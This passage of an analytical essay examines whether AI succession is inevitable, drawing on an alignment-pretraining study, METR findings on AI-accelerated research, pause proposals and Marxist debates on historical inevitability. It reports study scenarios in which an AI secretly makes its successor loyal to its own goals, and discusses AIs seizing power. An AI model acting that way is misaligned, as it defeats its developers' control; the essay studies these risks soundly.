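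Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading systems have, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most writing about AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text with about 1 per cent of invented documents added, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. The AIs in one model's documents misbehaved, while those in the other's considered misbehaving and decided against it.

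The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it went against what people intended. In one situation, an AI designing its own successor can give the successor the goals that its developers specified, or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like about two thirds of these. The researchers left the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

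| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added stories of misbehaviour had little effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points in the situations they covered, from slightly below the 50% expected from random choice to about 50%, and did not raise it in other situations. The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations they did not cover.

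Before releasing models, companies train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one trained on good examples. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that seeing examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to train away later. When they added such stories only near the end of the first stage, some of the harm lasted through the later training.

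The study is not enough to conclude that people should stop writing about dangerous AI. Removing nearly all writing about AI did help, but that included neutral and cheerful writing as well as gloomy forecasts, and it helped much less than adding good examples. The models were also too small to carry out a long task, so the researchers could only ask them to choose between two written answers. A model that chooses the right answer might still behave badly when doing real work. The invented documents showed AIs misbehaving, not humans deciding that resistance was pointless. The study is therefore evidence that writing about AI can affect how AI systems behave, which is a different route to a self-fulfilling prophecy from the defeatism that critics of the prudential argument have in mind.

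### When bleak forecasts rouse people

Some evidence suggests that claims of inevitability can also strengthen resistance. The message that the virus was unstoppable seems to have made some readers more determined to fight it. After Hayes and Clerk controlled for the increase in fatalism, readers of that message supported measures against the virus slightly more than people who had read nothing (d = 0.13). Similarly, Kay and colleagues cite research by Ceci and Kain, who argued that people sometimes move towards the candidate who is behind in the polls. Telling the public that AI will replace them will probably make some people more determined to prevent it.

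Believing that a danger is serious also differs from believing that it can't be stopped. In Mayer and Smith's surveys, people who saw climate change as a serious threat did more about it, and people who thought it unstoppable did less. Someone who says that AI could end human control, but that a treaty could prevent this, is expressing only the first belief. The two are easy to confuse because the same facts often support both. A very infectious virus is more frightening but also harder to avoid, and in Akesson and colleagues' experiment the difficulty of avoiding it seems to have influenced people more.

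Climate activists have long faced this problem. *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement*, based on a survey of participants in the 2019 Global Climate Strike, describes the link between hope and action as complex. It cites Kleres and Wettergren, who argue that activists in rich northern countries regard fear and hopelessness as unproductive and keep them out of their planning. It also cites Cassegård and Thörn, who found that stories set after the catastrophe, though they sound defeatist, can give some activists hope by helping them accept what they have lost. The study's hypothesis was that activists who had lost faith in cutting emissions would put more effort into another goal, preparing for a hotter world.

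A survey of people at a protest leaves out those who stayed home in despair, so it may make bleak forecasts seem more motivating than they are. Still, after talking with a man who spoke as though the matter was settled, Teslo wrote an essay urging more people to get involved while they still have a say.

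## Whether AI succession can in fact be avoided

Teslo's appeal makes sense only if people can still affect whether AI succession happens. If AI systems were going to take over regardless of what anyone believed, the charge of self-fulfilment would fail. Critics of the prudential argument therefore need some reason to think that people could avoid succession if they tried.

### Sutton's four steps

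The argument Sutton gave Patel for the inevitability of succession has four steps:

1. No government or organisation unites humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

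Step 1 is true, and no world government is forming. But states have often agreed to limit something without one, and only those able to build the most powerful AI systems need to agree to restraint. For now, these are a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. The number will probably grow as chips become cheaper and methods spread, so the lack of a common authority will matter more the longer governments wait.

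Restraint could slow step 2, in which people figure out how intelligence works, but probably couldn't stop it for ever, because people will stay curious about intelligence. Succession may not even require that understanding. Sutton contrasts children, whom we can make without knowing how their intelligence works, with designed minds, which we would understand. But companies today mostly train their systems first and try to understand them afterwards, so people could lose control to machines that nobody understands. Sutton thinks the large language models behind today's chatbots are a dead end because they imitate what people write instead of learning from experience, so his forecast doesn't rest on their recent progress.

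Step 3 is a prediction about what people will choose, so it is the natural step to prevent through restraint. Building AI beyond the human level takes chips, electricity and staff, and somebody has to decide to pay for them. Sutton may well be right that somebody will, but succession is inevitable on those grounds only if nobody could stop them.

Alignment work bears mainly on step 4. Humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, which supports Sutton. Among humans, the link between intelligence and power is much weaker, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb didn't get to decide how to use it. Sutton could answer that the gap between a superintelligence and us would be like the gap between us and other animals. But no animal helped design us. If people could build a very intelligent system that reliably acted as they intended, it might control enormous resources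 and still use them as people instructed.

Sutton's conclusion is also broader than AI succession, since he expects power to pass either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Someone could accept all four steps of his argument and still expect the augmented humans to stay in charge.

He told Patel that the four steps seem "clear and sure to happen". He needs to be that sure, because doubts about the separate steps add up. Someone who is certain of step 1 and gives each later step a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of all four at about 73 per cent. That makes the outcome alarmingly likely but not inevitable, and only if people carry on as they are.

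### The stream and the valley

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, offer historical evidence, which Sutton doesn't. In *The future of AI is already written*, they say they think physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed which technologies we will develop, and in roughly what order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which eventually reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

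Part of the evidence Barnett and his co-founders give is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. They quote Robert Merton as saying that independent multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and they see the same pattern in AI. Working from Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later.

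They also point to societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had been evolving separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

This is good evidence that individuals are replaceable. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, the world would still have had telephones, and an engineer who resigns from an AI company today may change just as little. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so the case doesn't show what happens when governments seriously try to prevent an invention. In the terms used earlier, it supports a high p but provides almost no evidence about q.

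Past failures to control technology bear on whether AI succession can be avoided. Catholic monarchies tried to restrain the printing press with licences and censorship, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for officials. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

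In the machinery and encryption cases, though, one country was trying to keep a technology from others while continuing to use it, whereas a joint attempt to stop would involve all the leading producers. Books, designs and software are also easy to copy. So is a finished AI model, if somebody steals or publishes it, but training a leading model takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to smuggle.

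Nuclear weapons are the strongest example in the essay. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries can give up nuclear power fairly easily because coal, gas and hydroelectricity can replace it, whereas nuclear bombs have no substitute. Many countries therefore built and kept them despite international efforts to limit them. Barnett and colleagues infer that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

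The record of restraint with dangerous technologies is mixed. Eighty years after Hiroshima, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and many others could have built them but have not, partly because of treaties and inspections and partly because an ally's weapons protect them. That is a lot of restraint for something so useful in war. Avoiding AI succession may take more, because the world has so far survived nine nuclear powers, but a single superintelligence that nobody could control might be enough for succession.

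The essay also argues only that machines will take over virtually all human jobs, which is not the same as succession. In a fully automated economy, people could still own the machines, vote and make the laws, as Moravec wanted. Full automation would probably make succession easier, because governments and companies that don't need people's work have less reason to care what people want. Barnett himself wrote earlier in 2025 that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within twenty years. But succession also requires humans to lose or give away control of the large decisions, and the history of aluminium and telephones is not evidence about whether they will.

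### Wheels, solar panels and clones

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* goes through the Mechanize essay claim by claim. The title compares the essay's argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago is no more neutral than his opponents, whose essay closes by recruiting engineers. His company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to serve individual people instead of replacing them.

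Drago's best-known counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, although the Maya built limestone causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that useful knowledge can be lost, as the recipe for Roman concrete was for nearly two thousand years.

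The absence of carts in Mesoamerica and the loss of concrete after Rome are evidence against the view that all societies must develop the same technologies in the same order. They are much weaker evidence that a society can deliberately give up a technology. As far as anyone knows, no Mesoamerican ruler considered the cart and forbade it, and the Romans' successors didn't choose to forget concrete. Mesoamericans also had no neighbours who used wheeled transport, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI today would have rivals looking to take advantage.

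Renewable energy is a better example, because people deliberately steered it. For a long time wind and solar power couldn't compete with coal and oil. Governments subsidised them anyway, producers learned to make them more cheaply, and they now compete on cost. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up a safer technology so that it arrives before a more dangerous one or displaces it. He wants the same for AI that assists workers and for powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

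This could work only if the safer kinds of AI were nearly as useful as the dangerous kind, and Barnett and colleagues think they won't be. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago replied in part that assistants were already producing value while autonomous agents were still unreliable. That was fair when he wrote it but is now out of date. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted and succeeding at 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding tasks, up by 50 percentage points in six months.

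Drago's argument from the history of AI is stronger. Google chose to publish the research behind modern language models, though keeping it secret might have made more money. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Drago argues that today's systems might have arrived decades later if those people had chosen otherwise. A delay that long would matter enormously to people who want time for alignment work, even if, as Mechanize's founders could reply, the systems would still have arrived.

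He also complains that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable. As he reads it, the position implies that a technology can't have been decisively important if people could have developed it but didn't, or if they rushed to develop it early. The complaint is only partly fair. One can often judge beforehand whether a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and if every country gave up one that plainly did, Barnett and his co-founders would be wrong. But their claim about the very long run is impossible to test, because a technology that people have done without for a century could always appear in the next one.

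Scientists have been able to attempt human cloning for about a generation, and Barnett and colleagues accept that the worldwide halt looks like a real counterexample to technological inevitability. They answer that even perfected cloning would give nobody a meaningful advantage for many decades, and perhaps for centuries. One generation of abstaining from cloning is therefore weak evidence about whether people would abstain from technologies with immediate benefits.

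The fact that countries gave up human cloning doesn't prove that we can stop AI. They lost almost nothing by forgoing it, so none of them had much reason to cheat, whereas an AI system can earn money on the day of its release. But even a temporary delay matters to the prudential argument. If governments held back superintelligence for a generation, people would stay in charge for some thirty more years and have that time to work out how to build it safely. Mechanize's founders allow that delay may be possible. They argue that humanity can't give up such a technology for good, which most advocates of a pause aren't asking it to do.

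A closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles that both had deployed. The missiles were valuable, and because the two governments distrusted each other, they let inspectors in to check. Giving up these missiles was easier than giving up superintelligence would be, because each side kept plenty of other nuclear weapons. Still, the treaty lasted for more than thirty years before it ended in 2019.

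### What such forecasts rest on

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that many people who forecast the future of AI disagree about history, though they often sound as though they disagree about engineering. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and ask what each side has to assume. These assumptions include whether a non-biological machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will keep accelerating, continue steadily or run into more and more bottlenecks.

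Confident extrapolation from growth curves has a poor record, whether it predicts runaway growth or a plateau. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent.

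Surveys of experts do not easily settle the question. Fisher and Severini examine the polls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014) to estimate when machines would match humans. Fewer than a third of the people contacted for the more recent poll replied, and those who answer a question about such machines have probably already taken the idea seriously. The results may therefore just reflect an older belief in inevitability.

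Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the boldest version of that belief in the 1980s and 1990s. He held that we could be surer that a "singularity", a point at which technology transforms humanity beyond recognition, was coming than of how it would come about. One of his reasons was that the prize for being first would be so large that people would stop at nothing to win it. Fisher and Severini reverse this reasoning, writing that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They offer no measurements, and their subject is human-level AI, not succession. But their point applies directly to step 3 of Sutton's argument, because "they won't stop" is partly a claim about what each developer believes about the others.

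### Research that speeds itself up

Some of the sceptical evidence that Fisher and Severini cite is less convincing than it was. They mention an estimate that research productivity across many fields halves about every thirteen years as the easy discoveries run out, but AI systems have now started to do AI research.

The most thorough outside study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and tentatively attribute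 about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. Outsiders also can't check most of what persuaded METR, because Anthropic removed it from the published report to avoid helping competitors. Still, a second METR study points the same way. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and found that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

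If the trend continues, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. That would make Sutton's step 3 much more likely to come true, and soon. The builders would also need fewer people to cooperate, since engineers who refuse to work on a project can't delay it much if machines do the engineering.

The outcome still depends on human choices. The machines need chips and power, which companies own and governments can regulate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and that one should expect it to go very badly. But he also writes that the laboratories could choose to stop, or the rest of us could stop them. The acceleration has mainly reduced the time left to do so.

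### Who has asked for a pause

In June 2026 Anthropic published a statement that newspapers reported differently. The Straits Times (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, wrote more carefully that the company wanted a coordinated way to pause.

The original, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, supports the careful version. They write that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development, but they don't ask anyone to stop now. They promise research on systems that would let developers check whether their rivals had stopped. If such systems existed, they say, Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause as long as the other leading developers verifiably did the same. They also write that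 recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

Anthropic acknowledges that a pause would be difficult to coordinate. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever secretly continued might take the lead. If one company stopped alone, it would do little beyond changing who is in the lead.

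Others were unconvinced. OpenAI had argued in a report the day before that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control, in a section headed with the claim that the race can't slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation close to a trillion dollars. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, but an offer to stop once everyone else has verifiably stopped requires nothing of a company until somebody builds the means of verification.

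By September, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development worldwide, although in January he had judged that even a substantial slowdown was not feasible. According to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), he said he had become convinced of the need for this over the previous few months, and he called for independent auditors and international rules. He was not asking for a halt, and said progress would still seem fast. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

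Within a year, some of the people best placed to call restraint hopeless were asking for it. What companies say they expect of one another has changed a great deal, but there is less evidence that their conduct has changed. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR finished its work in October, too soon for the September appeal to have had much effect, but nobody has yet shown that any leading company has slowed down.

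### Guardrails and chips

Companies can't sign treaties, but the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

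Taken literally, the Chinese phrase rules out AI succession, which is striking in an official account of a summit, but the phrase is not binding. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks mentions this. Arms control has often started with vague phrases, though many such phrases have produced no agreement.

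The United States is restraining China unilaterally. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Until then, Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. *The Business Times* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

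If Moonshot is right, computing power gives governments leverage over AI that they never had over encryption software. They could use that leverage to enforce a pause, or to penalise countries that stayed outside one. But this rule slows only one side, so Chinese officials may reasonably see it as an attempt to win the race, and may be less willing to believe that an American proposal to slow down is sincere.

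### Whether alignment is keeping up

Restraint gives more time for alignment work, and how much time is needed depends on how that work goes. Results from 2026 are encouraging for problems that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

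Anthropic describes an earlier experiment in which agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored the results from 0 per cent (the weak supervisor's own performance) to 100 per cent (the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers). Two people reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. So the acceleration that people fear in AI research generally can also apply to the work of making AI safe.

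In both experiments, however, humans first chose the problem and a way to score the answers, and the supervision method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Keeping control of a superintelligence would be a different sort of problem, because people would need confidence in how it would behave in untested situations, including ones where it could seize power and get away with it. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". At Anthropic, where Lindsey works, efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

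Even complete success at alignment wouldn't rule out succession. A perfectly obedient AI would let people stay in charge, but they could still hand over one decision after another because the AI was quicker and cheaper. Alignment work can weaken step 4 of Sutton's argument by making the transfer of power optional, but whether people then decline it is a political question.

### Expectations and incentives

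How much defeatism matters depends on which obstacles to a pause would remain if every government and company became confident tomorrow that it would succeed.

The parties would be much less suspicious of each other. Anthropic says it would probably stop if its rivals did, the heads of three other companies say they want a slower pace, and no government wants to be the only one to hold back. As far as these statements are sincere, the parties resemble the states in the earlier example that would join a pause if they expected enough others to. Telling them that the race can't be stopped lowers that expectation, which makes a pause less likely.

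Developers would still be tempted to cheat, and confidence that everyone else would stop might even increase the temptation, because carrying on could then bring a bigger lead. The problem is worse given METR's findings, because if AI has doubled the pace of research, six months of secret work now yields what used to take a year. The lead could also widen as the new models speed up the next round of research. A more hopeful forecast can't remove that incentive, but inspections and penalties might, perhaps through control of the chips.

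Believing that AI succession can be avoided does not by itself remove the technical obstacles to avoiding it. An alignment method that fails in unfamiliar situations will still fail in them, however hopeful its inventors are. Belief affects such problems only indirectly, by influencing how many people work on them and how much funding that work gets.

Without verification, secret work is too attractive for a pause in AI development to last, so sceptics are right that goodwill isn't enough. But somebody has to invent the verification methods, pay for them and persuade rivals to let inspectors in, and governments are unlikely to do that for a pause they think is impossible. Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build and that "We don't have that long". The belief that succession is inevitable may therefore do most of its damage now, by discouraging this work years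 before any government has to decide whether to sign an agreement.

The evidence doesn't show that AI succession is inevitable. It suggests that succession is likely if the present race continues, and that a permanent worldwide ban would be very hard to keep. A delay of years or decades is an intermediate possibility, which even Mechanize's founders don't rule out. Nobody knows how well a serious joint attempt at delay would work, because the countries and companies able to make one have so far only said they would like to.

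## Whether the argument undermines its own premise

Weighing treaties, chips and old inventions is slow work, and some critics of the prudential argument think they can skip it. If succession is going to happen whatever we do, they ask, why does anyone bother to persuade us to welcome it? People use this question to make three different complaints:

1. The argument refutes itself.
2. The argument is circular, because the evidence for succession includes the surrender that advocates recommend.
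3. If it matters whether people accept the argument, then succession depends on what people do.

Judging these complaints requires distinguishing two claims that advocates often conflate: "it will happen" and "it will happen whatever we do". Only the second is the inevitability premise.

### Making the forecast come true

A claim refutes itself if making it, or believing it, makes it false. "Nobody has ever written this sentence down" is false as soon as somebody writes it. Believing that AI succession will happen tends to do the opposite, making succession more likely. Suppose the chance of succession is 95 per cent if people mostly don't resist and 50 per cent if they mostly do, and that they are equally likely to do either. The overall chance is then 72.5 per cent. If a persuasive book convinces so many people to welcome AI successors that the chance of people mostly resisting falls to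 10 per cent, the overall chance of succession rises to 90.5 per cent.

Discouraging people from resisting doesn't make "it will happen whatever we do" any truer. Resistance would still cut the chance of succession from 95 to 50 per cent, and the book has only made people less likely to try it.

Over a longer period, acceptance could also make a false inevitability premise true. If governments expected succession and so never trained any inspectors, and let AI systems take over the army and the power grid, a later generation might find that resistance really was hopeless, although it wasn't when their parents accepted the premise. The complaint that the argument refutes itself is therefore wrong and damages neither claim, and critics who make it miss this more worrying possibility.

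### Counting the surrender as evidence

Anyone forecasting whether succession will happen should consider how many of its opponents have given up, since their defeatism is a good reason to believe it will. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov made this point about political change in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898). He expected many opponents of a change to try less hard once they came to believe it was inevitable, and he counted this among the circumstances that favoured the change.

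The reasoning becomes circular when somebody presents the forecast to those same opponents as a reason to resist less. Suppose a woman would support resistance if it could bring the chance of succession below 60 per cent. After the persuasive book comes out, she hears that the chance is 90.5 per cent and gives up. But the forecast is that high because the forecaster assumed that most people like her would give up. Her decision should depend on the chance of succession if people do resist, which is 50 per cent, so she should support resistance.

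Plekhanov might reply that opponents' despair reflects real weakness, since he thought they come to see a change as inevitable when the forces behind it are already numerous and strong. That is sometimes true, but the depositors in Merton's example lost confidence in a sound bank because of a rumour. Opponents of AI succession could similarly lose heart because they read an essay calling it inevitable.

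Much of the evidence for succession isn't circular. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, cite Hall and Héroult's discovery of how to smelt aluminium, which didn't depend on opponents losing hope. They also write that a country that turns AI down will soon be left far behind by all the others. This claim is more open to the charge of circularity, because it is true only if the others go ahead, which a treaty would be meant to change.

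Government plans raise the same difficulty. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites research by Bareis and Katzenbach showing that AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such stories lock governments in, because governments then have to make their investments pay off and their promises come true. Someone who cites these four strategies as proof that no government will stop is partly citing the governments' own belief that AI can't be stopped.

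The circularity objection therefore removes some of the support for "it will happen whatever we do", but doesn't affect "it will happen". It doesn't show that the stronger claim is false, since there might be better evidence for it.

### A party for the eclipse

One objection is that if persuading people matters, succession must depend on what they do. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler made a version of this objection in the 1890s against the Marxists, who said that socialism was bound to come but also organised parties to bring it about. Nikolai Bukharin, himself a Marxist, sets out Stammler's dilemma in *Historical Materialism* (1921). If socialism will come as surely as an eclipse, it doesn't need a party, since nobody would found a party to support an eclipse, but if it does need one, it might not come.

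Plekhanov thought the comparison absurd because human action is among the conditions for socialism but not for an eclipse. He said a plan to help an eclipse along could "arise only in a lunatic asylum". Bukharin adds that the next eclipse would arrive on time even if every human being died tomorrow, whereas there can be no socialism without people.

Plekhanov then argues that the idle believer has made an arithmetic mistake. Suppose an event will happen once a certain sum of circumstances, S, is in place, and a prophet shows that all of S will be in place by a certain date. A man who wants the event to happen exclaims "Good!" and goes to sleep until then. But S included the man's own work, *a*. While he sleeps, the circumstances add up to only S − *a*. If someone else does work worth *b*, and *b* equals *a*, the event still happens on time. Otherwise it may happen later, less fully or not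 at all.

The prophet also made a mistake by relying on a man who was about to fall asleep. She could correct her forecast by accounting for everything, including who would fall asleep and who would work harder because they felt sure of winning. The event would then happen on the date she predicted, but only because people did the work.

Chrysippus gave much the same answer to the idle argument, with a doctor in place of the party. Plekhanov still claims that socialism will come, but drops the claim that it will come whatever people do. He can do without the second claim because he wants his readers to work for the outcome he predicts. A Marxist can consistently tell supporters that socialism will come because they will fight for it, and that they should therefore fight.

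Advocates of the prudential argument can't use this answer, because they want people to stop resisting. They would have to tell opponents not to resist because succession is coming, when it is coming only because the opponents won't resist. That forecast might be correct, but it gives opponents no reason to give up. Similarly, a burglar might tell a householder not to lock the door because the burglary will succeed, when it will succeed only if the door is unlocked.

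### Inevitable because people are rational

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made Plekhanov's idea more precise. In "Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism" (1986), he held that an outcome can be inevitable because of what people will rationally do. He had already made this point in a footnote to *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, which Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) discusses. To the extent that Marx thought revolution inevitable, Cohen wrote, he thought so because of what rational people were bound to do, not in spite of it.

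For example, ten minutes after a fire alarm goes off in a cinema, the cinema will almost certainly be empty, because nearly everyone in the audience has a good reason to leave. But that prediction would be a bad reason for an usher to tell them to stay in their seats.

Cohen's formula makes the outcome depend on what people do, so it isn't fatalist, though a Marxist critic writing for Left Voice calls his view that. The charge is harder to dismiss when applied to the theory of history behind the formula. Widmer (2025), in *Max Adler's Neo-Kantian Reinvention of Marx's Notion of History*, reports that Cohen compared society's productive powers to a child, who is disposed to grow up but can't do it without help. According to *Analytical Marxism*, Cohen later admitted doubting whether the theory could be defended, but his point about the logic of inevitability doesn't depend on it.

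Successionists could adopt Cohen's formula and say that companies and governments will build AI successors because each of them, acting rationally, has good reason to. This would be a more respectable position than the image of the stream flowing into the valley, and it may well support the claim that succession will happen. But Cohen's account requires showing that rational people won't resist before concluding that succession is inevitable, whereas the prudential argument starts from inevitability and concludes that resisting would be irrational. An advocate who made both arguments would be reasoning in a circle.

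Rationality also doesn't always determine what will happen. In the earlier example of ten states considering a pause, rational governments could have reached either result, depending on what they expected of one another, so their rationality didn't make failure inevitable. The free-rider version fits Cohen's formula better, but even then governments can agree to penalize outsiders, which changes what it is rational to do.

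Kulveit makes a similar point against the Mechanize essay in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He grants that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent at present, but objects that the essay leaves no room for this to change. He thinks civilisation is trending towards acting more deliberately. One can doubt this trend, since governments have been slow to coordinate on much easier problems. But anyone who claims that succession will happen whatever we do has to rule out such a change, and governments' poor coordination today isn't enough to rule it out.

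Max Adler, an Austrian Marxist of the early twentieth century, kept the word "necessary" but, as Widmer reconstructs his view, based the necessity on moral judgements about how society ought to develop and not on any law of history. Some claims that AI successors are inevitable may work the same way. When Sutton calls AI the inevitable next big step and asks us to be proud of it, he may partly mean that the step ought to happen. If that is what "inevitable" means, he is making the value argument and would need to defend it on moral grounds.

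### Marx, Calvin and a job advertisement

Drago applies the old dispute to AI. He thinks that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable don't need to do anything for it. Marx, he says, taught that the workers' revolution was a law of history, yet wrote a very famous pamphlet to start one. Drago also says Calvin "behaved like he was wrong", because he preached incessantly to convert people while teaching that God had already decided who would be saved.

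This is unfair to both men. A Calvinist can say that God decreed the sermon along with the conversion. Plekhanov even used Calvin's doctrine as evidence that belief in inevitability can make people more active. He says Oliver Cromwell was probably sincere in thinking that his deeds were the fruits of God's will, and that this belief gave his striving for victory "indomitable power".

Marx may not have believed that revolution was guaranteed. The *Communist Manifesto* calls the workers' victory inevitable, but Gasper points out in *Is Marxism deterministic?* that a few pages earlier Marx and Engels wrote that class struggles can also end in the "common ruin of the contending classes". Gasper takes "inevitable" to be a flourish meant to spur readers on. *Fate and Will in the Marxian Vision* (2007) offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of determinism, which is that it lets people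 who already want a revolution justify what they were going to do anyway.

Drago's complaint works better against his real target, Barnett and colleagues, than against Marx or Calvin, who could both say that human effort was part of how the outcome would come about. That answer is harder for Barnett and colleagues to give, because they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". Their essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers."

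Drago thinks Mechanize needs engineers to believe in inevitability because good ones are scarce. He mentions that Meta reportedly had to raise a billion-dollar offer by half a billion before one researcher accepted. He was writing in October 2025, and scarce engineers probably matter less now that AI systems write most of the code at a company like Anthropic. But if even a few recruits can speed up automation, what happens depends at least partly on people's choices.

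### When, how and whether

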